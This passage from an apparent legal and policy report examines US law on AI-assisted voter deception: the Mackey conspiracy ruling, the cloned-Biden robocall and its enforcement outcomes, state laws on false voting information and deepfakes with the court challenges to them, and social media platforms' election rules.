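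The images he posted also differed from those the group had discussed, and he ignored members' suggestion about the wording. His repost did not help the prosecution either. Prosecutors had told the jury that it showed "two members of the War Room working together", but they later acknowledged that the other user had not yet joined.

Mackey shared the group's aim of helping Trump and hurting Clinton, but that aim was lawful. The judges refused to treat a general political purpose as an agreement to commit a crime, because that could make anyone in a campaign chat group a conspirator when another member broke the law.

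The ruling still allows Section 241 cases against organised groups. The judges accepted that a person who reads a plan in an online group and silently carries it out can be a conspirator. They also wrote that prosecutors had presented evidence of an unlawful agreement among the members who developed the posts. Investigators need evidence connecting each suspect to the plan, such as a reply or a post that closely follows what the group agreed.

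### What the Mackey ruling left open

The judges assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 can apply to tricking people out of their votes. They also left open whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right place, and did not discuss the First Amendment. Law professors had filed briefs on both sides, Richard Hasen for the government and Eugene Volokh for Mackey.

The ruling therefore did not decide that lying about how to vote is free speech, and the 2023 conviction does not prove that such posts are a federal crime. The Michigan Supreme Court's test in the Burkman case, which allows prosecution for intentional falsehoods about voting procedures, would fit a false offer to vote by text better than it fits a warning about debt collectors. But the test is an interpretation of a Michigan law and does not bind federal courts.

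### Section 241 and people who act alone

The appeals court suggested that Congress might have limited Section 241 to conspiracies because a group is more likely than one person to carry out a crime, its members are less likely to back out, and together they can do more complicated things. Generative AI makes the last reason less convincing, because one person can now do more without help. Section 241 requires two people to agree, so using a chatbot would not count, and neither would paying a software company that knows nothing of the plan.

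But the gap predates AI. Mackey needed no skill or software, because he downloaded his first two images from a public message board. AI matters more for projects that used to need several people, such as a robocall in a convincing voice.

AI may also make agreements harder to prove. The court would have counted near-identical images as some evidence that Mackey was working with the group. If conspirators have software reword each message, that evidence disappears. Two strangers may also get similar results by giving the same tool similar instructions. Prosecutors will probably have to depend more on what suspects wrote to one another and on any records AI companies keep of what users asked for. This evidence could also help to show whether someone was joking.

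### The message in Biden's voice

Kramer's robocall went out on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The speaker accused Republicans of pushing Democrats to vote in the Republican primary, told listeners to save their votes for November and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for.

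Kramer gave the calling company a list, drawn from the state's 2020 primary, of people he thought likely to vote Democratic. He did not choose them by race or ethnicity. The script drew on Democrats' distrust of Republicans, which has little to do with a community's history with police or government.

The message was not a clear case of procedural deception. The FCC concluded that it falsely told people they could not vote in both the primary and the November election, but the script never stated such a rule. A listener could also take "save your vote" as bad strategic advice, which would usually be protected political speech. The false identity was much easier to establish, since Biden had not recorded the message and the caller ID number was not Kramer's.

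### Cost, speed and reach

Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. By 10:13 Kramer had two versions of the $150 recording. The calling company, Voice Broadcasting, made 9,581 calls between about 6:15 and 7:12 the next evening. The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that later sued Kramer, says the whole operation took 36 hours.

The voice cost about 1.6 cents per call. It is unclear how many people heard the message. Kramer had first asked for around 25,000 calls, but he told investigators he had sent it to 5,000 people. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* of March 27, 2025 estimates about 10,000 calls, "and perhaps significantly more".

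The clone cost only $100 less than the roughly $250 Wohl paid a voice actress in 2020. More importantly, the actress played an unknown campaigner, whereas software let a street magician imitate the president in just over an hour. Like the Internet Research Agency's impersonations, a voice clone exploits trust that the audience already has in someone else, but the agency spent months building its personas, while Kramer needed only a weekend.

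The FCC thought Kramer needed the false caller ID as well as the cloned voice, because a call from his own number would have been less convincing. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer when the call seems to come from their own state.

The three voters who later sued him all realised the voice was not Biden's, and all voted. They are not a representative sample, and none of the rulings includes an estimate of how many people stayed home. Biden's fame helped expose the call, since reporters could ask the White House about it the next day. If someone cloned the voice of a less prominent person, such as a local organiser, a denial would probably spread more slowly and reach fewer of the people who had heard the recording.

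### Six outcomes from one robocall

Regulators, state prosecutors and voters all took action over the calls, with very different results.

| Date | Action | Main legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | FCC against Lingo Telecom, the phone company | Rules on verifying caller ID | $1 million settlement |
| September 2024 | FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine |
| March 2025 | Voters and the League against Lingo Telecom | Section 11(b) and robocall laws | Dismissed by agreement |
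| May 2025 | Voters and the League against Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting | Section 11(b) and robocall laws | Consent judgment with a compliance plan |
| June 2025 | State prosecution of Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts |
| November 2025 | Voters and the League against Kramer | Section 11(b) and robocall laws | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban |

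All six came after the primary, and only the two FCC actions came before the November 2024 election.

### The $6 million fine

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The violation was using a false number with that intent, so a human impressionist reading the same script from the same false number would also have broken the law. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of Kramer's intent and as a reason for a larger penalty.

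The regulators checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because they considered the conduct deliberate and egregious. At that rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per violation.

Basing the case on caller ID let the FCC avoid most of the argument about the script. The FCC found that Kramer had meant to deceive voters, and also that he had meant to harm the former state party chair whose number he used, because he expected confused recipients to call that number. The second finding would hold even if a court read the script as merely bad advice. But the caller ID law does not apply to someone who makes the same recording and calls from their own number or posts it online.

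### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on FCC fines

Kramer never answered the FCC's notice and has refused to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (June 4, 2026) makes his refusal look less like defiance. AT&T and Verizon argued that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial by fining them over their handling of customers' location data. The Court ruled for the FCC, eight to one, but only because the fines are not binding.

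An FCC fine of this type does not oblige anyone to pay. If the person refuses, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which can choose to sue within five years of the order. The government must then prove its case to a jury as though the FCC had found nothing. Until a court orders payment, no interest accrues and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the person in other proceedings.

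The justices were not considering Kramer's case, but their ruling almost certainly applies to his fine because the FCC used the same procedure against him and cited the same provision on collection. The FCC released its order on September 30, 2024, so the Justice Department has until the end of September 2029 to sue. By the same reasoning, the deadline for the $5,134,500 fine against Wohl and Burkman would be June 2028.

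The government could lose at trial, since one jury has already acquitted Kramer. But it would face a lower standard of proof and a narrower question in a civil case. It would need to show that he knowingly used a false number and meant to deceive or harm someone, and he has told investigators that he chose the number deliberately.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more people may now refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue. The Justice Department might decline to sue because of limited resources, weak evidence or other priorities. Phone companies have more reason to pay than Kramer does, because they deal with the FCC regularly and care about their reputations. Lingo's $1 million penalty is less open to challenge, because the company agreed to pay it in a settlement.

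### The acquittal

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. In June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted him on every count.

According to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025), an Associated Press report, Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI in campaigns, because clients kept calling about it and hardly any rules existed. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Biden was not on the ballot but won through write-in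 votes, and the party later seated the state's delegates.

The evidence for the warning defence is mixed. Kramer told investigators he had chosen the former party chair's number because he knew its owner would publicise the call, which fits a plan to attract attention. But the day after the calls he texted the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and he did not publicly admit his role until the magician had spoken to the press. A person who wanted to demonstrate the danger could have played the recording to journalists instead of to thousands of voters.

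Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the jurors believed Kramer's account of his motives, accepted the straw-poll argument or had a reasonable doubt. The acquittal does not establish that the calls were legal, and it does not bind other courts.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued in March 2024. They relied on Section 11(b) as well as the federal law against unwanted recorded calls and two state laws about political calls. They asked for an emergency order in April 2024, and the judge refused it 11 months later. He found they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without the order and that their request was not specific enough. He also thought the two League organisations had only barely shown a right to sue.

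Kramer never appeared in court, so the plaintiffs won by default. Magistrate judge Talesha Saint-Marc calculated the damages in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal robocall law and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Saint-Marc tripled this $2,500 to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, for a total of $22,500 for all three voters. The district judge accepted these recommendations in November 2025.

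Kramer said he had not responded to the suit because a jury had already acquitted him. Saint-Marc had explained in the report that the acquittal does not matter, because criminal charges require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. The damages are much smaller than the FCC fine, but they are legally binding, so the voters can go back to court to collect them.

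Damages for each call could make a large campaign expensive, even though AI makes the messages cheaper to produce. Only three voters sued, but if all 9,581 calls had reached different people, and each had sued and won $7,500, Kramer would have owed about $72 million.

The nationwide ban covers deceptive robocalls that frighten voters, manipulated recordings of people who have not consented, false caller ID on election calls and political recordings that do not name their sponsor. It applies only to phone calls, so Kramer could post the same recording on social media without violating it. Saint-Marc rejected a broader request that Kramer obey the relevant laws, because an order must describe the forbidden conduct precisely enough for a court to enforce it. Lawyers seeking a quick order before an election will need similarly exact wording.

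The judgment is a weak precedent for challenging AI-generated voter intimidation, although the League called it a critical one. When a defendant does not appear, the judge accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so no one contested whether the call amounted to intimidation or coercion. The judge had earlier ruled only that this was plausible enough for the case to continue. The plaintiffs argued that the call implicitly threatened that people who voted in the primary would lose something in November. That threat is much less direct than a warning about police or debt collectors, and a defendant with a lawyer might well dispute it.

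Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under Section 11(b), a point on which judges disagree. A federal judge in Washington State allowed such suits in 2023, one in Alabama rejected them in 2025, and a federal appeals court suggested the same year that only the attorney general can enforce the section. According to the League of Women Voters, the Justice Department supported the League's right to sue. If courts rule against private suits, enforcement of Section 11(b) will depend on the Justice Department, as collection of FCC fines already does.

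### Which laws apply to one person using AI

Kramer seems to have had no co-conspirators. He said in a radio interview that neither the magician nor the calling company knew what he was planning. If that is true, neither Section 241 nor the Ku Klux Klan Act would have applied to him, because both require a conspiracy. Most of the laws that did apply to him dealt with telephone calls.

| Law | Requires a conspiracy? | What it covers | Result in these cases |
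|---|---|---|---|
| Section 241 | Yes | Agreements to injure people in exercising their rights, by any means | Mackey's conviction overturned |
| Section 11(b) | No | Intimidation, threats or coercion, by any means | Default judgment against Kramer |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | No | False caller ID used to defraud or harm | $6 million fine, not binding without a jury verdict |
| Federal robocall law | No | Recorded or artificial voices, without consent | $500 per voter, tripled |
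| New Hampshire's two laws on political calls | No | Recordings that do not name their sponsor, calls that misrepresent their origin | $2,000 per voter, tripled |

The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial ones under the federal robocall law. A lone operator who uses a cloned voice in phone calls could therefore be liable under several laws. If the same person posts a false voting rule on social media, none of the three telephone laws applies, Section 241 requires a second person, and Section 11(b) requires intimidation, threats or coercion. Any law in the table would have been hard to apply to Mackey. Unless another federal law applies, prosecutors would need a state law against false voting information.

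### Making phone companies check

A person with AI software can write and record a message alone, but still needs a company to place thousands of calls. For Kramer, Voice Broadcasting took the order, its sister company Life Corporation supplied the dialling equipment, and Lingo Telecom carried many of the calls.

The FCC moved fastest against Lingo. On February 6, 2024, 16 days after the calls, it ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told other phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. For a phone company, that threat may be more serious than a fine. The FCC later proposed a $2 million penalty for apparently breaking its rules on verifying caller ID. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers and their numbers more carefully. Like the case against Kramer, this one was about the caller's number,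 so the FCC did not have to argue that a phone company should police what people say.

Life Corporation (2024) told the court that having to review every message in detail was unworkable and did not fit its business of leasing equipment. Both calling companies also objected to being held responsible for a scheme that Kramer had designed (Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation, 2024). This second argument was stronger for Life, because Voice Broadcasting's staff had added a sentence to the end of the recording, with Kramer's permission, before the calls went out.

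The judge refused to dismiss the case against the companies in March 2025, and by May they had agreed to check messages after all. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledge that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". They must now obtain a signed statement for every caller ID, confirm that the client using the number is the one who signed for it, and have an employee listen to each recording before dialling begins. If the employee finds a false number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client further business and alert the authorities. The judge can enforce these terms as a court order.

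These checks would probably have stopped Kramer's call, because an employee who heard the president's voice on a consultant's order would have had good reason to ask questions. They would work less well against a message like the 2020 robocall, which had an unknown woman's voice and an accurate caller ID. An employee would have to know that the claims about mail voting were false, or at least recognise that they might frighten people. The companies promised training on election misinformation, but the agreement does not require them to consult election officials. Sending doubtful recordings to the relevant election office would be a simple addition.

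Checking can also harm legitimate callers. A civil rights group might record a truthful warning about harassment at polling places, and a cautious employee might reject it as intimidating. The group could lose its contract and its money days before the election, and the agreement provides no way to appeal.

The agreement covers only these two firms, although New York's attorney general obtained a similar one from Message Communications after the 2020 robocalls. A sender can look for a company that has made no such promise, or one abroad. But every calling company needs a phone carrier, and the FCC can tell other carriers to stop accepting that carrier's traffic.

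## Writing laws against false voting information and election deepfakes

No federal law clearly forbids one person, acting alone, from posting a false claim about voting rules on social media. States have tried to address this with two kinds of law. False-information laws forbid knowingly false claims about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote. Deepfake laws forbid realistic AI depictions of candidates or require them to be labelled. Both kinds restrict political speech, and by late 2026 federal judges had blocked some laws of each kind under the First Amendment.

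### When the First Amendment protects a lie

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Six justices agreed that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Governments can still punish lies that cause a recognised legal harm, as in fraud, where someone acts on the lie and suffers a loss as a result.

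Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test.

The Supreme Court has mentioned lies about voting procedures only in passing, in a case about Minnesota's ban on political apparel at polling places. Minnesota argued that "Please I.D. Me" buttons could make voters think they needed photo identification. The Court struck down the ban in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (Roberts, 2018). But Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, added in footnote 4 that the Court did not doubt a state's power to ban messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures.

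The footnote was not needed to decide the case and does not explain what such a ban must look like. The Michigan Supreme Court relied on the footnote in 2024 when it allowed the prosecution of Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl to continue. A federal appeals court read it much more cautiously two years later.

### Laws against false voting information

The Movement Advancement Project's *Protections Against Election Disinformation* lists 12 states that explicitly ban knowingly spreading false information about voting. About a third of eligible voters live in them. Other states may also be able to prosecute such lies, since Michigan prosecutors did so under a general election law from 1846.

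Minnesota's law is a good example of the type. Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, quotes its text, which has three main elements:

1. The sender transmits information, by any means, within 60 days of an election.
2. The sender knows that the information is materially false.
3. The sender intends it to impede or prevent another person from voting.

The information can concern the time, place or manner of the election, who is eligible, or physical danger to people who vote. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges or sue. Anyone injured can also sue for damages, and a court can add a civil penalty of up to $1,000.

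A law like this would fit Douglass Mackey's vote-by-text images better than Section 241 did, because it would cover someone acting alone. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that the images were not a joke. The law would fit Kramer's robocall less well, because the script never stated a false voting rule outright.

The States Project's *Ensure Voters Get Accurate Information*, a model bill for state legislators, covers information that the sender knew or "should have known" was false. It could therefore apply to a volunteer who repeats a chatbot's wrong deadline without checking it, whereas Minnesota's law would not.

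### Why Minnesota's law lost in court

Minnesota lets people with felony convictions vote once they leave prison, even if they are still under supervision. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, which won the apparel case, believes and publicly argues that the state constitution bars them from voting until their sentences end. It sued to stop officials from using the false-information law against it. Anoka County counterclaimed for damages and an order to stop the group from breaking the law.

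On August 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed a trial judge's refusal to block the law. Judge David Stras, writing for the three-judge panel, first considered whether the First Amendment protects false statements about voting at all. The state argued that the amendment protects opinions about who should be able to vote but not false claims about who can. Stras replied that the two are hard to separate when one side cites the constitution and the other cites a statute.

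Nor did the law fit the exception for fraud, because prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had acted on the false information. On the footnote in the apparel case, Stras wrote that states may ban messages that mislead voters, but only in ways the First Amendment otherwise allows. The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the law failed for several reasons:

- The state has contact details for everyone under supervision, so it could tell them their rights instead of punishing people who say otherwise.
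- Because any injured person can sue, political opponents could use the law to harass the group.
- The law covers only falsehoods that keep people from voting. Someone could legally advertise that 16-year-olds can vote.

Stras also objected to a provision that lets a court stop someone from speaking if there is a "reasonable basis" to expect a violation. With a 60-day window, the election could be over before a higher court reviewed the order.

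The ruling is preliminary and protects only the Alliance and its members. Minnesota can still enforce the law against others, though anyone it prosecutes will cite the decision. Stras left the state's separate bans on voter intimidation and interference for the trial judge to consider, and rejected the claim that their wording was too vague.

A false election date would be easier to punish than the Alliance's claim. The Alliance has a legal argument and apparently believes it, so it probably does not "know" the claim is false. Nobody can sincerely argue about a date printed on the ballot. The state also would not know who had received a false date, so it could not simply write to them with a correction. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes a brief in the Mackey case arguing that bans on "easily verifiable" falsehoods raise fewer First Amendment concerns.

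But two of the court's objections would also apply to a false date. The law would still not require proof that anyone acted on the lie, and it would still ignore falsehoods that encourage ineligible people to vote. Legislators could fix the second problem by covering those falsehoods too. Requiring proof that someone acted on the lie would make the law much harder to use. Prosecutors found nobody whom Mackey's images had tricked out of voting, and the three voters who sued Kramer all voted.

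The Michigan and Minnesota rulings are hard to reconcile. The Michigan justices thought the footnote supported their three-part test for the 2020 robocall, which is close to what Minnesota's law requires. The Eighth Circuit's decision binds federal courts in Minnesota and six other states, the Michigan decision binds courts in Michigan, and the question is open elsewhere.

The dispute over felony convictions matters especially to Black voters, who are overrepresented among people with prison sentences. Someone under supervision who hears that voting is illegal has good reason to stay home, because voting while ineligible could lead to a new charge. Stras suggested that probation officers could pass on the correct rule. An officer can speak about it with authority, but a person who distrusts the justice system may also want to hear it from a local group.

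### Laws against election deepfakes

Deepfake laws are far more common. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states that have passed one. Twenty-nine were in effect in August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), and courts had blocked California's and Hawaii's.

Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive political deepfakes even if they carry a label. Most of the other states require a label, usually only in the 90 days before an election. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when.

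Minnesota's election deepfake law, passed in 2023, applies to realistic fakes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a violation requires distributing a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. The sender must also know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 legislators extended the ban to the period before party nominating conventions and barred candidates convicted under it from holding office.

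The table covers the main rulings on deepfake laws, along with the ruling on Minnesota's false-information law.

| Law | What it does | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove or label deceptive election deepfakes | Struck down, August 2025 | Conflict with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts |
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive election deepfakes and lets recipients sue | Struck down, August 2025 | Restricted too much speech, too vague |
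| Hawaii Act 191 | Requires disclaimers on deceptive AI election ads | Struck down, January 2026 | First Amendment |
| Minnesota deepfake law | Bans deceptive deepfakes before elections | Still in force; appeals court refused to block it, February 2026 | One challenger was not covered, the other waited too long |
| Minnesota false-information law | Bans knowingly false voting information | Blocked for one group, August 2026 | Restricted too much speech of one kind and too little of another |
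| Montana SB 25 | Requires disclosure of deepfakes in campaign material | Blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026 | Restricted more speech than necessary |

### Kohls v. Bonta

California's laws were a response to a video by Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 Kohls used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign ad labelled as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom condemned it and signed the two bills that September. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The institute represents Kohls, so its account is partisan, but the court's opinion supports its description of the outcome.

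AB 2839 covered fakes that would look authentic to a reasonable person and were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fake depictions of election officials, voting machines, ballots and polling places that could undermine confidence in the result. An AI photo of someone stuffing ballots into a mailbox could have violated it, even if the photo showed no candidate. This part of the law came closest to covering a message that voting is pointless because the election is rigged.

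Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, agreed that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but found that the law went much further than necessary. It punished only deepfakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one. It required proof that harm was likely, not that any had occurred, and it let any recipient sue. The law allowed satire with a label, but Mendez thought compulsory labels would "kill the joke", and Kohls said the formatting rules would have made the label too big for the video.

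California appealed in September 2025, and the case appears to still be pending. At least part of the appeal concerns AB 2655, which Mendez rejected under Section 230, not the First Amendment. A state could therefore write a deepfake law that satisfies the First Amendment and still be unable to apply it to platforms.

### Whether narrower laws do better

Minnesota's deepfake law is among the broadest and remains in force, while the state's much narrower false-information law lost in court, so these rulings do not show that courts strike down broad bans and uphold narrow ones. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) reports that Montana's law was milder still, since it required disclosure and did not ban anything. A political committee had altered photos of candidates on its flyers, for example by adding pride flags. Three candidates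 complained, and the committee sued. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* recounts that the judge applied strict scrutiny and granted an order covering only the plaintiffs.

Minnesota's deepfake law has survived for procedural reasons, and no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls also sued there, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had voted for the law. The trial judge found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because they carried a parody label. Franson had shared an unlabelled copy, but waited 16 months after the law passed before asking the court to block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A separate request by X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, failed in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it, as Law360's *X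 Corp. v. Ellison* reports.

The judges' objections are more useful to drafters than the count of cases won and lost. The judges criticized laws that let a wide range of people sue, cover only one side of a dispute, or punish a falsehood without proof of harm. A law limited to verifiable facts, such as the date and the ways to cast a ballot, and enforced only by public officials would avoid some of these problems. No federal court upheld such a law in the cases described here, so it is uncertain whether one would survive a challenge.

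Stras and Mendez also thought that governments should correct falsehoods before punishing them. Courts have had little evidence on whether corrections work. Minnesota submitted two expert statements arguing that corrections could not counter deepfakes, but the judge threw out one because it included fake citations generated by ChatGPT, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

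### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after Kramer's robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice".

The ruling changed less than its timing suggests, because the law already covered Kramer's message as a recording. It matters more for AI that holds a live conversation, where there is no recording and a campaign might have argued that a realistic voice was not artificial. It does not apply to AI-written posts or texts.

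In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case about junk faxes, that trial judges do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the robocall law. A judge hearing a voter's lawsuit could therefore reject the FCC's view that AI voices are "artificial" under that law, although the word seems clearly to cover them.

### Stalled federal bills and pressure on the states

Congress has considered laws of both kinds and passed neither. In 2012 senators debated S. 1994, a bill against knowingly false information about the time or place of a federal election or about who may vote. Critics asked why it was necessary when federal law already banned intimidation. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2012), a witness replied that the bill would clarify the law on false information. Existing law did have a gap there, and if the bill had passed, prosecutors might not have needed to prove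 that Mackey joined a conspiracy.

A later Senate bill would have banned deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates. A committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Axios reported in August 2026 that House Democrats planned to push election deepfake legislation the following year if they won back the House. Days before the midterms, there was still no federal law on AI in elections, and the political scientist Lia Merivaki advised state and local governments to set their own rules (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*).

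Some in Washington want to limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge those laws. The order, summarised in Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, cannot cancel a state law by itself. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* accuses the administration and some Republicans in Congress of trying to override state laws without offering voters any federal protection.

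Private parties, not the Justice Department, have brought the challenges in the table so far. If Congress overrode state AI laws, deepfake laws would be most at risk. Laws against false voting information would probably survive, because they apply to a lie sent "by any means" and do not mention AI.

### A boycott call from an invented activist

Suppose an operator invents a Black activist, as the Internet Research Agency (IRA) did in 2016, and uses AI to write posts arguing that neither party deserves a vote. The posts don't misstate any voting rules or threaten anyone.

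| Law | Does it reach the posts? | What would bring them within it |
|---|---|---|
| False-information laws | Almost certainly not | A false date, place, voting method or eligibility rule |
| Deepfake laws | No | A realistic fake of a real candidate |
| Section 11(b) | No | A threat or intimidation |
| Federal robocall law | No | Sending the same message by recorded or AI-voice call to mobile phones without consent |
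| Ban on foreign campaign spending | Probably not | A foreign sender who spends money to support or oppose a named candidate |

A Minnesota prosecutor might argue that the activist's identity is materially false information. But the law requires an intent to "impede or prevent" voting, and persuading someone not to vote does not clearly do either. After the Eighth Circuit's ruling, a court is unlikely to read the law that broadly.

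Hawaii's Act 191 was unusual because it covered deceptive ads that risked "changing the voting behavior of voters" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). It might have covered an AI video in which a real local pastor appeared to call for a boycott. In July 2026 Hawaii passed a law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent, which might cover the same video. That law would probably not apply to an invented activist, because there is no real person whose consent is needed. California's AI Transparency Act does not help either, because it does not require disclosures in text.

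Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money in connection with American elections. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court interpreted the ban to cover speech that expressly supports or opposes a candidate, but not general arguments about issues. Under that reading, the ban would probably cover the IRA's Instagram ads for Jill Stein but not a boycott call that named no candidate, even though the boycott call is the one that discourages voting.

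In 2018, prosecutors instead accused the IRA of conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the agencies that enforce the rules on campaign spending and foreign agents. That charge was about hiding the operation from the government, so it did not depend on what any particular post told voters. But the IRA's staff never stood trial, and prosecutors dropped the case against the one Russian company that appeared in court.

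An American who ran the same persona alone would probably break none of these laws. Some states forbid false claims about who sponsored election material, and those laws might apply if the operator used a real organisation's name. Asking followers for money under false pretences could be fraud. But merely lying about one's identity is close to what Alvarez did.

A law banning political messages sent under false identities would threaten activists who use invented names because they fear harassment or police attention. These activists often belong to the communities the law would be meant to protect. Social media companies have more freedom to act because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private firms.

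## What to expect of social media platforms and AI companies

A private company can remove the invented activist's boycott posts whenever its rules allow. Social media platforms decide how far a message spreads, and AI companies control some of the tools for creating it. Both have written election rules, which the platforms have relaxed since 2020 and some AI companies have tightened.

### What the platforms forbid

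Meta, YouTube, X and TikTok all ban false information about when, where and how to vote. They also ban networks of fake accounts and accounts that impersonate people or organisations. Their rules differ more on advertising and AI. The table gives the main rules the companies had published by 2025. They rewrite these rules often, so anyone reporting a message should quote the current wording.

| Platform | False voting rules | Political ads | Realistic AI content |
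|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Removes them | Allows them if the advertiser confirms its identity and names who paid | Political advertisers must disclose it |
| YouTube | Removes them | Allows them on similar terms | Creators must disclose it |
| X | Bans them, but mainly labels posts and limits their reach | Allowed them again in 2023, after a ban dating from 2019 | Bans deceptive fakes likely to cause harm |
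| TikTok | Removes them | Has banned them since 2019 | Creators must label it |

Douglass Mackey's vote-by-text images would break all four companies' rules. Meta also prohibits false claims that immigration officers are at a polling place, a kind of threat that courts have found hard to classify.

Since 2019 Meta has refused ads that describe voting as pointless or advise people not to vote, but it lets users make the same argument in ordinary posts. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) made its boycott calls mainly in unpaid posts, so the ad rule would not have stopped most of them. Meta's ban on fake accounts would have stopped them, and Meta used it against the Ghanaian network in 2020 and STOIC in 2024. A reviewer who suspects a persona is therefore more likely to succeed with a report about who runs the account than with one about its opinions.

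Ad targeting rules have tightened since the IRA selected people interested in "Malcolm X". Google limited US election advertisers to age, gender and location in 2020, and Meta removed ad categories that referred to race, religion or political views in 2022. Targeting by race is now less convenient but still possible, because a sender can reach a racial group by choosing its neighbourhoods, as Judge Marrero reasoned about the 2020 robocall.

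### Why the platforms moderate less than in 2020

Platforms added many election rules around the 2020 vote and later dropped some of them. From December 2020 YouTube removed videos claiming that widespread fraud had changed the result. It stopped in June 2023, saying that removal could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. X cut back moderation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and argued for limiting the reach of harmful posts more often than deleting them.

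In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and replacing it with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the fact-checkers politically biased. The company was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes, which would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals daily.

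That is a serious argument, because automated systems can mistake genuine Black and Latino activists for fakes and cut them off from their audience. But it is much stronger for disputed claims about fraud than for a false election date, which a reviewer can check in a minute. The companies seem to agree, since all four kept their bans on false voting rules. Political pressure may also have played a part. Bernard (2026) recalls in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Donald Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison over a politically neutral donation to election offices in 2020.

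Meta's announcement that it was ending fact-checking also included a less publicised change that may matter more to targeted communities. Meta said its automated scans would concentrate on severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and that it would wait for a user to report less severe ones. It did not say which group voter suppression belongs to. If Meta counts it as less severe, a false message in a community's feed stays up until someone in that community reports it.

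### How well the platforms enforce their rules

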